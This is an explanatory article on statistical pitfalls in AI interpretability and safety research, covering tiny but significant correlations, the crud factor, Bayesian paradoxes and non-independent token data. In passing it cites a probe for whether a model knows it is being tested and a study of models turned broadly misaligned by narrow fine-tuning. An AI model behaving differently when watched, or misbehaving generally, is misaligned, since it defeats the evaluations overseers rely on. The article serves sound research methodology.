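# Statistically Significant but Tiny Effects in Interpretability and Alignment Research

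## What a significance test says and what an effect size says

A significance test measures how unusual a result would be if there were no real effect, while an effect size measures the size of a difference or the strength of a relation. When a study has a lot of data, as studies of AI models usually do, even a tiny effect can be statistically significant.

Suppose a team asks a language model 100,000 factual questions and records, for each answer, whether it is false and how active one particular feature inside the model was. The correlation between the two is r = 0.02, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one. If the feature were unrelated to false answers, a correlation at least that far from zero would occur in about one in 4 billion studies of this size, a p-value far below the usual thresholds for significance. Yet the feature accounts for only 0.04% of the variance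 in whether answers are false, and knowing its value would barely help someone guess whether an answer is true or false.

Both numbers are correct, but a paper that reported only the first could easily lead readers to think the team had built a lie detector.

### What researchers measure in a model

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and transforms them layer by layer to predict the next word. The intermediate numbers are called activations. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain how a model produces its outputs by studying its internal workings. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys its methods.

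A probe is one of the simplest interpretability tools. It is a small classifier or regression that researchers train to read a property, such as whether a statement is true, from a model's activations while the model stays fixed. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information but, as Zhang and colleagues stress, it doesn't show that the model uses it.

Single neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an auxiliary network meant to solve this problem. It represents the activations at one point in the model using a new set of features, typically 16 to 128 times as many as the activations have dimensions, and it is trained to use only a few of them at a time. Each feature is called an SAE latent. Ideally, a latent responds to one recognisable thing, such as mentions of food. The feature in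 the opening case could be a latent of this kind.

Probes and latents by themselves show only correlations, so researchers intervene on a component to test whether it affects the model's output. In ablation, they set the component to zero or to its average value and measure how much the output changes. In steering, they add a vector to the activations to push the model towards some behaviour. This vector is often the difference between the average activations on examples with and without that behaviour. A circuit is a subset of components and connections that researchers claim carries out a particular behaviour. They usually test this claim by disabling everything outside the circuit and checking whether the behaviour remains.

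In safety evaluations, researchers give a model a set of prompts or tasks and count how often it does something unwanted, such as lying or helping with a harmful request. The result is a rate, such as 3% for 12 harmful answers in 400 attempts. Researchers often want to know whether this rate differs between two models or conditions. A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026) suggests running each case repeatedly.

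### The p-value and its relatives

A significance test is an attempt to reject the null hypothesis, which is the assumption that there is no effect. In the opening case, the null hypothesis is that the true correlation between the feature and false answers is exactly zero. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis were true.

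With 100,000 independent examples and no true relation, chance typically moves a correlation away from zero by about 1/√100,000, or 0.0032, which is called the standard error. The observed correlation of 0.02 is 6.3 standard errors from zero. If there were no true relation, the probability of a result at least that far from zero in either direction would be about 2.5 in 10 billion, based on a bell curve.

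Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, add a condition that traditional definitions of the p-value leave out. The calculation assumes the null hypothesis and everything else in the statistical model, including how the researchers sampled the examples and that nobody chose to present this result because its p-value was small. A tiny p-value is a sign that at least one of these assumptions is wrong, though not necessarily the null hypothesis.

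Researchers usually compare the p-value with a threshold, most often 0.05, and call a result at or below it statistically significant. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026) explain in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* that this habit mixes two older ideas. Ronald Fisher treated the p-value as a graded measure of evidence in a single study. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson wanted a rule, fixed before seeing the data, that would limit how often decisions were wrong in the long run. The error rate in their rule is the 0.05 threshold, not the p-value of a single study.

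A confidence interval comes from running the same test against values other than zero. The values that the test does not reject at 0.05 form the 95% interval, which in the opening case runs from about 0.014 to 0.026. If researchers built intervals this way in study after study, and their assumptions held, 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. This interval excludes zero, which is equivalent to the result being significant at 0.05. But its upper end is only 0.026, so the data are also strong evidence against any correlation large enough to be of much use for spotting false answers.

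Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. If the true correlation is 0.02, a study of 1,000 examples has roughly a 10% chance of reaching p ≤ 0.05, while a study of 100,000 is practically certain to.

### Common misreadings

Lytsy and colleagues collected 55 studies, with more than 15,000 participants in total, of how researchers, students and professionals interpret these numbers. Error rates are high even among people who teach the subject. In one study, 80% of methodology instructors and all of the psychology students got at least one of six true-or-false questions about a significant result wrong.

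People often mistake the p-value for the probability that the null hypothesis is true. Suppose researchers run 1,000 tests with 80% power and a significance threshold of 0.05, and 100 of the tests involve a real effect. About 80 of those 100 tests will be significant, and so will about 45 of the 900 tests with no real effect. About 45 of the 125 significant results, or 36%, are therefore false positives. This percentage depends on how many of the tested effects are real, which the calculation of a p-value does not take into account.

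Another mistake is to read p = 0.01 as meaning that 99% of repeat studies would also be significant. Greenland and colleagues point out that even if the true effect is exactly the size observed, a repeat of the same design has a 50% chance of producing a larger p-value than the original. It is also a mistake to take a non-significant result as proof that there is no effect. The 1,000-example study above would miss a real correlation of 0.02 nine times in ten.

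The misreading that matters most here is that a significant effect must be an important one. In a survey reviewed by Lytsy and colleagues, 35% of 418 academic psychologists in Spain agreed that it must. In another study in their review, students asked to estimate effect sizes from only the word "significant" or "non-significant" associated significance with large effects. The American Statistical Association tried to correct this misreading in 2016, in a statement that Wasserstein and Lazar introduced in *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*. According to the statement, even a tiny effect can have a small p-value when a study has enough data or measures precisely enough. Ten years later, McKinney and colleagues repeated the warning to people who evaluate language models.

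### Measures of effect size

Collecting more data does not by itself increase an effect size. The table below converts the opening correlation of 0.02 into several common measures of effect size, both for a model that answers half the questions falsely and for one that answers 5% of them falsely.

| Measure | Definition | No effect | Half of answers false | 5% of answers false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
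| Correlation r | Strength of the linear relation between two quantities, from −1 to 1 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| r squared | Share of the variance in one quantity that a linear relation with the other accounts for | 0 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |
| Cohen's d | Difference between two group averages, divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread) within the groups | 0 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Accuracy above chance | Share of correct guesses, minus the share from always guessing the commoner answer | 0 | 0.8 points | 0 points |
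| AUROC | Probability that the feature is more active on a random false answer than on a random true one | 0.5 | 0.511 | 0.526 |
| Difference of two rates | Rate of false answers in the half of the examples where the feature is most active, minus the rate in the other half | 0 | 1.6 points | 0.7 points |
| Ratio of two rates | The first of those rates divided by the second | 1 | 1.03 | 1.15 |

*General formulae for transforming Pearson's r to the scale of Cohen's d* (Metsämuuronen, 2026) gives the conversion from r to d. For two groups of equal size, d = 2r/√(1 − r²), which is about 2r when r is small. If a share p of the examples falls in one group, the formula becomes d = r/√((1 − r²) × p(1 − p)), so the same r corresponds to a larger d when one group is rare. Even so, both values of d are well below 0.2, the conventional threshold for a "small" effect.

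AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of false answers a detector catches against the share of true answers it wrongly flags, as the cut-off for flagging moves from strict to lenient. *Interpreting the concordance statistic of a logistic regression model* derives the formula AUROC = Φ(d/√2), where d is Cohen's d and Φ(x) is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of x. The formula assumes that the feature's values form a bell curve in each group, and the accuracies and rates in the table also assume that the two curves have equal width. SAE latents are zero on most inputs, so the last four rows are rough guides for them.

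Accuracy can be misleading when one kind of answer is rare. McKinney and colleagues give the example of a medical condition that appears in 5% of notes. A model that always answers "negative" is 95% accurate but misses every case. For the same reason, the accuracy gain in the last column is zero, even though the correlation is 0.02, the same as in the column beside it.

Correlations can also make an effect look too small when the outcome is rare. *Effects May Both Increase or Decrease in the Long Term* discusses a well-known result on aspirin and heart attacks, where r was 0.034, which is about 0.1% of the variance when squared. In that result, the risk of a heart attack fell from 1.71% to 0.93%, a difference of 0.78 percentage points and a relative cut of 46%. Similarly, if an unwanted behaviour in a safety evaluation doubles from 1 in 1,000 answers to 2 in 1,000 between two models, and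 the testers collect equally many answers from each, the correlation between model and behaviour is about 0.013. The doubling may well be worth knowing about, even though this correlation is weaker than the one in the opening case.

### Why the problem takes its own form in AI research

An interpretability team that wants 100,000 examples instead of 10,000 mostly needs more computing time, whereas every additional patient in a clinical trial requires more money and time. The team can therefore choose its sample size, which roughly determines how small an effect will pass the test. This holds best for correlations. Interventions take more computation because each ablation typically needs its own run of the model, and *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems in that field, notes that many current interpretability findings still rest on small sets of examples.

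With a very large sample, a null hypothesis of exactly zero is easy to reject. The textbook chapter *Criticisms of Null Hypothesis Significance Testing* notes that such a hypothesis can almost never be exactly true for a continuous outcome. Suppose the feature in the opening case responds to dates, and the model gets questions about dates wrong slightly more often than other questions. Then the correlation of 0.02 would be real, but it would have nothing to do with the model representing its own answers as false.

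The number of things to test is also unusual. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a public release of SAEs for the Qwen family of language models, covers all 64 layers of a 27-billion-parameter model, with about 80,000 latents per layer, or more than 5 million in total. If a researcher tested all of them against an unrelated label, about a quarter of a million would pass the 0.05 threshold on average. *High-Dimensional Statistics* therefore lists methods for testing thousands of neurons at once among the contributions statisticians could make.

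*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a small demonstration of what happens without such methods. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "significant" brain activity using a standard analysis. The AI version uses BERT, an older language model, with random weights, so it has learned nothing. It correlates the main directions of variation in each layer with whether each of 300 sentences from film reviews is positive or negative. Some of the correlations are significant at p < 0.05.

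The demonstration deliberately omits any correction for multiple comparisons, and according to the paper, these correlations probably would not survive one. But a probe on the same random network also predicts sentiment better than chance, and that is harder to dismiss as luck. The activations depend on the words of a sentence even when the weights are random, so the probe can use real information about the sentence. Testing it on more sentences would only make its result more significant.

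## How a large sample makes a weak correlation significant

When a relation is real, its test statistic grows with the sample, even if the relation stays just as weak. For a correlation r in n independent examples, the usual test statistic is

t = r × √((n − 2)/(1 − r²))

The t statistic is the correlation divided by its standard error. If both quantities are rescaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, the best-fit straight line predicting one from the other has slope r and leaves a share 1 − r² of the variance unexplained. The standard error of the slope is the square root of (1 − r²)/(n − 2). The formula subtracts 2 from n because the fit estimates two numbers, the line's slope and intercept.

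When r is small, 1 − r² is almost 1, so t is roughly r√n. A result is significant at 0.05 if t is more than about 1.96 from zero, so the weakest correlation that passes is about 1.96/√n. With a hundred times as much data, a correlation one tenth as strong will pass.

| Examples (n) | Smallest r with p ≤ 0.05 | Share of variance at that r | p-value if the observed r is 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.20 | 3.9% | 0.84 |
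| 1,000 | 0.062 | 0.38% | 0.53 |
| 10,000 | 0.020 | 0.038% | 0.046 |
| 100,000 | 0.0062 | 0.0038% | 2.5 in 10 billion |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0020 | 0.00038% | below 10⁻⁸⁸ |

The last column shows that the correlation is equally weak in every row. The first row also shows a problem with small samples, since a true correlation of 0.02 can only be significant in 100 examples if the study happens to overestimate it about tenfold. This is one reason why the statistician Gelman, in *He's a history teacher and he has a statistics question*, warns against trusting significant results from small, noisy studies.

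Large samples produce so many significant results because true correlations are rarely exactly zero. When the true correlation is exactly zero, a larger sample does not produce more false positives. The observed correlation tends to shrink as the sample grows, but the threshold for significance shrinks at the same rate, so 5% of studies reach significance at any sample size.

### Why exact zeros are rare

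Two quantities that have no effect on each other will still be correlated if they share a cause. Suppose one has a correlation of 0.2 with the cause, the other has a correlation of 0.1, and nothing else links them. If the relations are linear, their correlation with each other is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. With several independent causes, these products add up, and the total is exactly zero only if the positive and negative products cancel.

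The psychologist Paul Meehl used the term "crud factor" for the background of real correlations between variables. *Why Summaries of Research on Psychological Theories Are Often Uninterpretable* (Meehl, 1990) illustrates it with a questionnaire that 57,000 Minnesota high school seniors answered in 1966. Meehl and his colleague David Lykken compared 45 variables, such as birth order, religion, career plans and hobbies, in all 990 pairs. Of these pairs, 92% were significantly related, and more than 78% had a p-value below one in a million. For example, 67% of the students in one branch of the Lutheran church sang or played an instrument, compared with 58% in another. Meehl stressed that these relations were stable facts with real causes, not false positives, although he found some of them "completely baffling".

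*Everything Is Correlated*, by the writer Gwern, collects many similar results. In a 2007 study of 4,286 British women, Smith and colleagues correlated 96 behavioural, social and physiological characteristics with each other. Chance alone would have made about 228 of the 4,560 pairs significant at 0.05, but 2,447 were. Most of these correlations were weak, with a median of 0.08. William Starbuck, a researcher on organisations, reported an average of about 0.09 across 14,897 correlations from three journals. This figure may overstate the background level, because researchers tend to publish variables that they expect to be related. Gwern also simulated 1,000 unrelated variables with 1,000 observations each. Only 0.2% of the correlations were stronger than 0.1, so chance is a poor explanation for the correlations in the real data.

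The crud factor makes it easy to confirm a worthless theory. Meehl imagined researchers who draw a theory from one pot and a pair of variables from another, then guess the direction of the correlation. If background correlations average 0.30 and each study compares two groups of 37 people, about a third of these arbitrary predictions are significant in the guessed direction. As the samples grow, the share approaches one half. In 2004 Niels Waller tried this with more than 81,000 people's answers to a personality questionnaire, guessing at random whether men or women would score higher on each item. 46% of his guesses were significant and in the right direction, according to Gwern's collection.

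The size of the background is less certain than its existence. Meehl admitted that nobody had accurate figures for it, and *Crud (Re)Defined* (2020) criticises psychologists for using this poorly understood idea as a convenient way to dismiss results they don't want. Researchers would do better to measure the background in their own field, as Christopher Ferguson and Moritz Heene did for aggression research in a 2021 study that Gwern includes. They correlated delinquency with 15 variables that had little theoretical connection to it, and some of the correlations were near or above 0.10. They advised against treating any correlation weaker than 0.10 as support for a hypothesis.

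Random assignment largely removes the problem because it breaks the link between the group someone is in and everything else about them. Meehl excluded pure experiments from his argument for this reason. Daniel Lakens, in another piece from Gwern's collection, compared ten outcomes in a dataset of 6,344 people. None differed significantly between two groups the original researchers had formed at random, but seven differed significantly between men and women.

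### Correlations inside a network

A model's activations probably have a crud factor too, because the model computes them from text, and the properties of a text are closely connected. For example, some topics use rarer words than others, and some kinds of word tend to come near the start of a document. The position of a token (a word or piece of a word), its frequency and the topic can therefore all act as shared causes.

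Suppose an SAE latent has a correlation of 0.2 with how rare the words in a question are, and false answers have a correlation of 0.1 with word rarity. If nothing else connects the latent to false answers, their correlation is 0.02, the same as in the opening case. As with the questions about dates, the link would be real even if the latent represented nothing about truth.

Weak correlations between SAE latents can also be significant in a large sample, even though the latents are zero on most tokens. Suppose two latents are each either on or off, and each is on for 1% of tokens. For their correlation to be zero, both would have to be on for one token in 10,000. If they are never on together, their correlation is about −0.01, which gives a p-value of about 0.001 in 100,000 tokens. This calculation treats all tokens as independent, but tokens from the same document are not.

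Interventions avoid part of the problem, because researchers can compare the model's outputs on the same prompts with and without a component, so a difference in topic cannot explain the result. An effect of exactly zero is still unlikely. Lykken held a stronger view than Meehl, that everything in psychology also *influences* everything else, and this view fits neural networks fairly well. An active component usually feeds into later layers, so removing it tends to change the output probabilities at least slightly. However, ablating a latent by setting it to zero has no effect if it was already zero.

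Lykken wanted each field to estimate its typical background correlation, so that researchers could compare new findings with it. That estimate is much easier to get in a network than in a survey of people. A team that finds a correlation of 0.02 between a latent and false answers can calculate the same correlation for several thousand randomly chosen latents. If many of them reach 0.03, the finding is unremarkable, however small its p-value.

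### The Jeffreys-Lindley paradox

Bayesian statistics offers a different objection to small p-values in large samples, one that treats a correlation of exactly zero as a real possibility. A Bayes factor compares how probable the data are under two hypotheses. If it favours the null hypothesis by 14 to 1, the odds on the null should be 14 times what they were before anyone saw the data.

The null hypothesis says that the correlation is zero, which is specific enough to calculate a probability for the data. "Not zero" is too vague, so the calculation also needs a prior, a distribution of how plausible each possible correlation was beforehand. The physicist Cousins (2013), in *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics*, gives an approximate formula for a bell-shaped prior centred on zero:

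Bayes factor for the null ≈ (τ/s) × e^(−z²/2)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the prior, s is the standard error of the result, and z is the number of standard errors between the result and zero. The formula works when τ is much larger than s.

Suppose a study of 100,000 examples finds z = 2.5. The correlation is about 0.008 and the p-value is 0.012, so a test at 0.05 rejects the null hypothesis. A common default for a Bayesian test is the unit-information prior, which contains as much information as a single observation. Its standard deviation τ is √n times the standard error s, so τ/s is √100,000, or about 316. The Bayes factor for the null hypothesis is approximately (τ/s) × e^(−z²/2), or 316 × 0.044 = 13.9, so the same data favour the null hypothesis by about 14 to 1. If the two hypotheses were equally likely at first, the null hypothesis now has a probability of 93%.

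This happens because the prior spreads probability over a wide range of correlations, nearly all of them much stronger than 0.008. The result is 2.5 standard errors from zero but much further from most of the values the alternative hypothesis allows. The discrepancy grows with the sample size. Under the same kind of prior, a result at z = 2.5 favours a real correlation by about 2 to 1 with 100 examples, but favours the null hypothesis by about 44 to 1 with a million.

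Harold Jeffreys described this difference in 1939, and Dennis Lindley called it a paradox in 1957. Robert (2013), in *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox*, mentions a test for extrasensory perception in which the p-value was far below 0.05 but the Bayes factor favoured the null hypothesis by a factor of 12.

In the opening case, z is 6.3 and the same formula favours a real correlation by about 1.5 million to 1, so the paradox does not apply. With 100,000 examples and this prior, the two methods disagree only about correlations between roughly 0.006 and 0.011. *Resolving Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox* (2025) correctly objects that z cannot stay fixed as the sample grows if the true value differs from the null hypothesis. More data would therefore eventually show which hypothesis is correct, but a team with one dataset and z = 2.5 still has to interpret that result.

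The answer depends heavily on the prior. The next table applies the exact formula for a bell-shaped prior to the same result each time, z = 2.5 with 100,000 examples.

| Standard deviation of the prior (τ) | Bayes factor |
|---|---|
| 1 (unit information) | 14 to 1 for the null hypothesis |
| 0.1 | 1.4 to 1 for the null hypothesis |
| 0.02 | 3.3 to 1 against it |
| 0.007 | 5.5 to 1 against it |

A prior standard deviation of 1 is a strange choice for a correlation, which must lie between −1 and 1. A much narrower prior makes more sense for anyone who expects weak correlations, and with it the evidence for the null hypothesis disappears. Still, no prior of this shape gives more than 5.5 to 1 against the null hypothesis here, which is weaker evidence than many readers would expect from p = 0.012.

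Cousins points out that more data do not remove this dependence, although they usually do when researchers estimate the size of an effect. He also sees no clear reason to prefer the unit-information prior, partly because it is often hard to say what counts as one observation. *Objective Bayesian approach to the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox* (2020) eliminates the paradox by constructing priors that represent complete indifference to the sample size.

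The crud factor also conflicts with the paradox. If nearly everything is correlated, a correlation of exactly zero is almost impossible, and it makes little sense to give it a prior probability of one half. Cousins shows that the paradox can still arise if the null hypothesis covers a small range around zero, but this range must be much narrower than the standard error. With 100,000 examples the standard error is about 0.003, so if background correlations in a network often reach 0.02, a range that includes them is too wide, and the crud factor is the better guide. The paradox matters more when an effect of exactly zero is credible, for instance when researchers randomly split runs of one unchanged model into two groups and compare them.

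### Stricter thresholds, minimum effects and tiny truths

One response is to require smaller p-values for larger samples. *50 shades of Bayesian testing of hypotheses* (2022) restates Jeffreys's conclusion that the threshold for rejecting the null hypothesis cannot stay at a fixed number of standard errors as n increases. With the unit-information prior, the Bayes factor favors neither hypothesis when z is about √(ln n), which is a p-value of about 0.03 for 100 examples, 0.002 for 10,000 and 0.0002 for a million.

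A stricter threshold helps with borderline results but does little about the crud factor. As the sample grows, the stricter threshold for z rises very slowly, while z for a real correlation grows with √n. A correlation of 0.02 needs about 9,600 examples to pass the usual threshold and about 25,000 to pass the stricter one, which is a small obstacle when examples are easy to get. Lin and colleagues, who in 2013 surveyed studies with very large samples, likewise wrote that reducing the p-value threshold "does not really help" (quoted by Gwern).

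Changing the null hypothesis deals with the problem more directly. Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann argued in 1954, in a passage Gwern reproduces, that researchers usually want to reject a hypothesis only if it is wrong by enough to matter. A team could decide beforehand that a correlation below 0.1 is too weak for its purpose and test against that value instead of zero. The feature in the opening case would fail this test, since its whole 95% interval lies far below 0.1. *50 shades of Bayesian testing of hypotheses* notes that replacing the exact zero with an interval also avoids the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox.

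But a theory may still have to explain a tiny effect. Cousins argues that in tests of the basic laws of physics no effect is too small to be interesting, because a slight departure from a predicted value can reveal a particle or force at energies that experiments cannot reach directly. Physicists have theories that predict exact values, and they calibrate their detectors with great care, so they have a reasonable chance of telling a new force from an equipment fault.

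Psychologists disagree about whether this attitude suits their field. Götz and colleagues argued in 2021 that psychology should accept small effects as the norm, partly because an effect can accumulate over time or across a large population. They compared psychology with genetics, where many genes each contribute a little. *Not all effects are indispensable* replies that more than one such mechanism probably acts on an effect outside the laboratory, so researchers can't assume it will grow. Primbs and colleagues (2022) agree that psychological phenomena have many causes but consider the comparison with genetics confusing.

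Meehl observed that more data make a test harder to pass for a theory in physics, which predicts a number, and easier to pass for a theory in psychology that predicts only some difference or correlation. In interpretability, if an account of a network predicts a correlation of 0.05 between a latent and false answers, 100,000 examples can easily show that the true value is closer to 0.02. An account that predicts only a positive correlation faces a much weaker test, since with that much data a random guess about the direction would succeed almost half the time.

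## How many independent observations a study has

The calculations so far assume that the examples are independent, meaning that knowing one would not help predict another. Data from language models often violate this assumption. One response can contain thousands of tokens, a researcher can sample hundreds of responses to one prompt, and one template can produce dozens of prompts that differ only in a name or a number. The effective sample size is the number of independent observations that would provide as much information as the dataset, and it can be hundreds of times smaller than the number of rows.

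Tokens from one response resemble each other because the model computes each token's activations partly from the tokens before it. According to *Priors in Time* (2025), 500 tokens of context can explain up to 80% of the variance in a token's activations. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that after an SAE latent becomes active, its signal remains in the activations of later tokens. Separate responses to one prompt share its topic and difficulty. Prompts from one template share a structure, so a model that misreads one will probably misread others.

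### The design effect

Survey researchers have the same problem when they interview many people in each of a few villages. They measure it with the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to work by the statistician Leslie Kish in 1965. It is the variance of an estimate divided by the variance the estimate would have if the same number of observations were independent. For groups of equal size,

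design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of observations in each group. The intraclass correlation ρ (rho) is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between groups, which is also the correlation between two observations from the same group. If each observation has variance σ², two observations from the same group have covariance ρσ². The sum of a group's m observations then has variance mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ², which is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times the variance it would have if the observations were independent.

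The effective sample size is the number of observations divided by the design effect. Suppose a team records how active a latent is at 5,000 tokens in each of 20 responses, and ρ is 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 4,999 × 0.1, or about 501. The 100,000 values therefore carry about as much information as 200 independent ones, and a standard error that ignores the grouping is about 22 times too small. Longer responses would barely help, because no response can carry more information than 1/ρ independent values, which is 10 here. Adding another 20 responses would double the effective sample size.

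With 200 independent values instead of 100,000, the correlation of 0.02 in the opening case would have a p-value of 0.78. This applies when the other variable is constant within each response, such as whether the final answer is false. If both variables change from token to token, the ρ in the formula is roughly the product of their intraclass correlations. When each is 0.1, the design effect is about 51 and the effective sample size is about 2,000, provided that the relation between the variables is the same in every response.

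In *Who Gets Named* (2026), four models answered each of 120 prompts five times. The intraclass correlation within prompts, ρ, was 0.258, so the 2,400 answers were worth about 407 independent ones. The correlation can be much higher when a model repeats the same judgment. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) asked seven models to judge ten times whether an answer agreed with a reference answer. On the half-correct, half-incorrect part of the benchmark, ρ was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten ratings were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

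### Probes that recognise the response

Dependent data can also make a probe look far more accurate than it is. Bogdan (2025) showed this in a LessWrong post. He had a small reasoning model, R1-Qwen-1.5B, respond to 50 questions from the MMLU benchmark and collected the layer 10 activations at every token, more than 10,000 in total. He then trained a simple classifier to tell which of the 50 responses a token came from. It was right over 90% of the time, compared with about 2% by chance. He suspected an error because the accuracy was so high, but another type of classifier still reached 65%.

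Suppose researchers train a probe to predict, from a single token, whether a model's final answer is correct. They test it with five-fold cross-validation, which means dividing the examples into five parts, training on four and testing on the fifth, and repeating this until each part has been the test set. If they divide the tokens at random, almost every response has tokens in both the training data and the test data. All tokens from one response have the same label, so the probe can score well by identifying which response a token came from and using the label it learned for that response, and it may have learned nothing that would help with a new response.

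This kind of leak has affected published results. An earlier version of *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) reported that a probe could pick the reply a person preferred 84.5% of the time. The analysis turned each pair of replies into two rows, the difference between their activations and the negative of that difference, and then split the rows at random, so many test rows were exact negatives of training rows. Accuracy was 61.5% in the corrected version, which kept each pair on one side of the split and also fixed a separate problem with cut-off text.

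A leak can also push accuracy below chance. Another of Kirin's probes labelled single replies as preferred or rejected, with only 21.75% accuracy. The training data often contained a test reply's partner, which came from the same conversation but had the opposite label, and the probe tended to give the test reply its partner's label. The corrected accuracy was 54.9%. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) describes the same reversal in a different dataset, where accuracy at one layer was 24% with a random split of rows and 56% with a split by example.

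Leakage between training and test data inflates some probes' scores much more than others. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) used a dataset with several questions about each scientist. One probe on a Llama model scored 0.765 when all questions about a scientist stayed on the same side of the split and 0.904 with an ordinary split. Another probe scored 0.908 and 0.917, respectively. *PRISM* (2026) checked a published probe for whether a model knows it is being tested, and found that 676 of the 1,370 test examples had a paired example in the training data. But a classifier that used only the text's words, not activations, reached about 96% with or without the leak. Words such as "test" and "hypothetical" were a more serious problem for that probe than the split.

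### Pooling values from different responses

Pooling values across responses can make the evidence for a relation look overwhelming even when the relation holds in barely more than half of the responses. Bogdan gives an example with 20 responses and about 200,000 values, in which two quantities are positively related in 11 responses and negatively related in the other 9. If every value counts as a separate vote, the split is 110,000 to 90,000, about 45 standard errors from even. A sign test counts each response once. Twenty tosses of a fair coin split 11 to 9 or more unevenly 82% of the time, so p = 0.82.

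He and his colleagues had faced this choice in a study of how sentences in a model's reasoning depend on each other. For each of 20 responses, they had two matrices of links between sentences, one based on changes in the model's outputs and the other on the text. Each matrix had between 1,000 and 40,000 elements, and pooling them would have treated more than 100,000 elements as independent. Instead, they calculated the correlation within each response and reported the average, along with the fact that 18 of the 20 correlations were positive. A sign test on that count gives p ≈ 0.0004. Pooling the elements would have given a much smaller p-value, but this is still strong evidence that the relation is usually positive in responses like these.

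If two quantities both happen to be high throughout some responses and low throughout others, they will be correlated in data pooled across responses even if they are unrelated within every response.

### Ways to analyse grouped data

The simplest remedy is to reduce each group to one number, such as an average or a correlation, and run an ordinary test on those numbers. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, recommends this when researchers want to draw a conclusion about the groups themselves. It loses little information when ρ is high, because the extra values in each group added little.

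For probes, the usual remedy is grouped cross-validation, which keeps all examples from one group on the same side of each train/test split. This prevents overlap between groups from inflating the test score, but the probe can still learn the peculiarities of the training responses. Bogdan warns that more data from the same responses can make a probe worse, and in one project he kept a single data point from each response. The groups are not always obvious. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) found identical or nearly identical activations from short or formulaic responses on both sides of a split, and had to group the duplicates together.

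Confidence intervals must also account for grouped data. A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data with replacement and redoing the calculation on each sample. When the data are grouped, researchers should resample whole groups. Kirin's companion paper, *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), does this by resampling questions instead of individual answers.

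A multilevel model keeps all the values and estimates the variation within and between groups together. It can also let the strength of a relation vary between responses. Bogdan considers it technically the most proper method for data like his, but advises against it in most interpretability papers because few readers would know it. Clustered standard errors, which are common for benchmarks, are another option. Both methods become unreliable when there are few groups, and Lin then recommends special corrections or checks with other methods.

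Researchers who use a permutation test can choose to shuffle labels only within groups, so that differences between groups cannot produce the result. This works if the values within each group are exchangeable, meaning that swapping them would make no difference if the null hypothesis were true. Tokens within a response usually aren't exchangeable, because neighbouring tokens are too similar. Shuffling within a response also does nothing if all its tokens have the same label, as they do when the label is whether the answer is correct. A test of whether a latent predicts correct answers therefore has to shuffle the labels of whole responses.

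All of these methods require researchers to decide what the groups are, and Lin advises doing so before collecting the data. The choice can change the conclusion. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) is a benchmark of questions about industrial equipment, built from 118 expert-written rules. Comparing the two best models across 5,180 questions gives p = 0.154, while comparing their average accuracy on each rule gives p = 0.507. Neither result is significant, but the test by question makes the leading model's advantage look more convincing than it is.

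A dataset can have far more rows than groups. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, studied models that behave badly in general after training on bad advice on a narrow topic. One set of 5,200 answers came from 8 prompts. Analyzing by answer instead of by prompt would give the same average, so the average would not reveal the mistake, but the confidence interval could be about 25 times too narrow.

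An interval that is too narrow can also support a false claim that an effect is *absent*. In another of Nadaf's tests, 195 prompts seemed to rule out any effect larger than 0.4 standard deviations, but many were paraphrases and only 75 were distinct. Nadaf therefore concluded only that the test had not found an effect.

### Many answers to one prompt

If a team collects 10,000 answers to one prompt, it can estimate very precisely how often the model gives a harmful answer to that prompt. This is useful if the prompt itself matters, for example because attackers are known to use it. But the 10,000 answers contain almost no information about how the model responds to other prompts.

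Suppose a model gives harmful answers 10% of the time on average, and the rate varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. *Realized versus Population Reliability* (2026) gives the variance of the estimated average as (B + W/n)/Q, where B is the variance between prompts, W is the variance between answers to the same prompt, Q is the number of prompts and n is the number of answers to each. Here B is 0.01 and W is 0.08, which gives the following standard errors for 10,000 answers.

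| Prompts | Answers to each prompt | Standard error of the average rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10 points |
| 100 | 100 | 1.0 points |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.42 points |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.30 points |

A team that used one prompt and treated its answers as independent would calculate a standard error of about 0.3 points instead of 10. The team could not discover the mistake from its own data, because one prompt gives no information about how much results vary between prompts.

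For a fixed number of answers, the best way to estimate the average is to collect one answer per prompt. Repeated answers make sense when new prompts are expensive. The best number of answers per prompt is then √((c/a) × (1 − ρ)/ρ), where c is the cost of a prompt and a is the cost of an answer. In this example ρ is 0.11, so if a new prompt costs ten times as much as an answer, the team should collect about nine answers per prompt.

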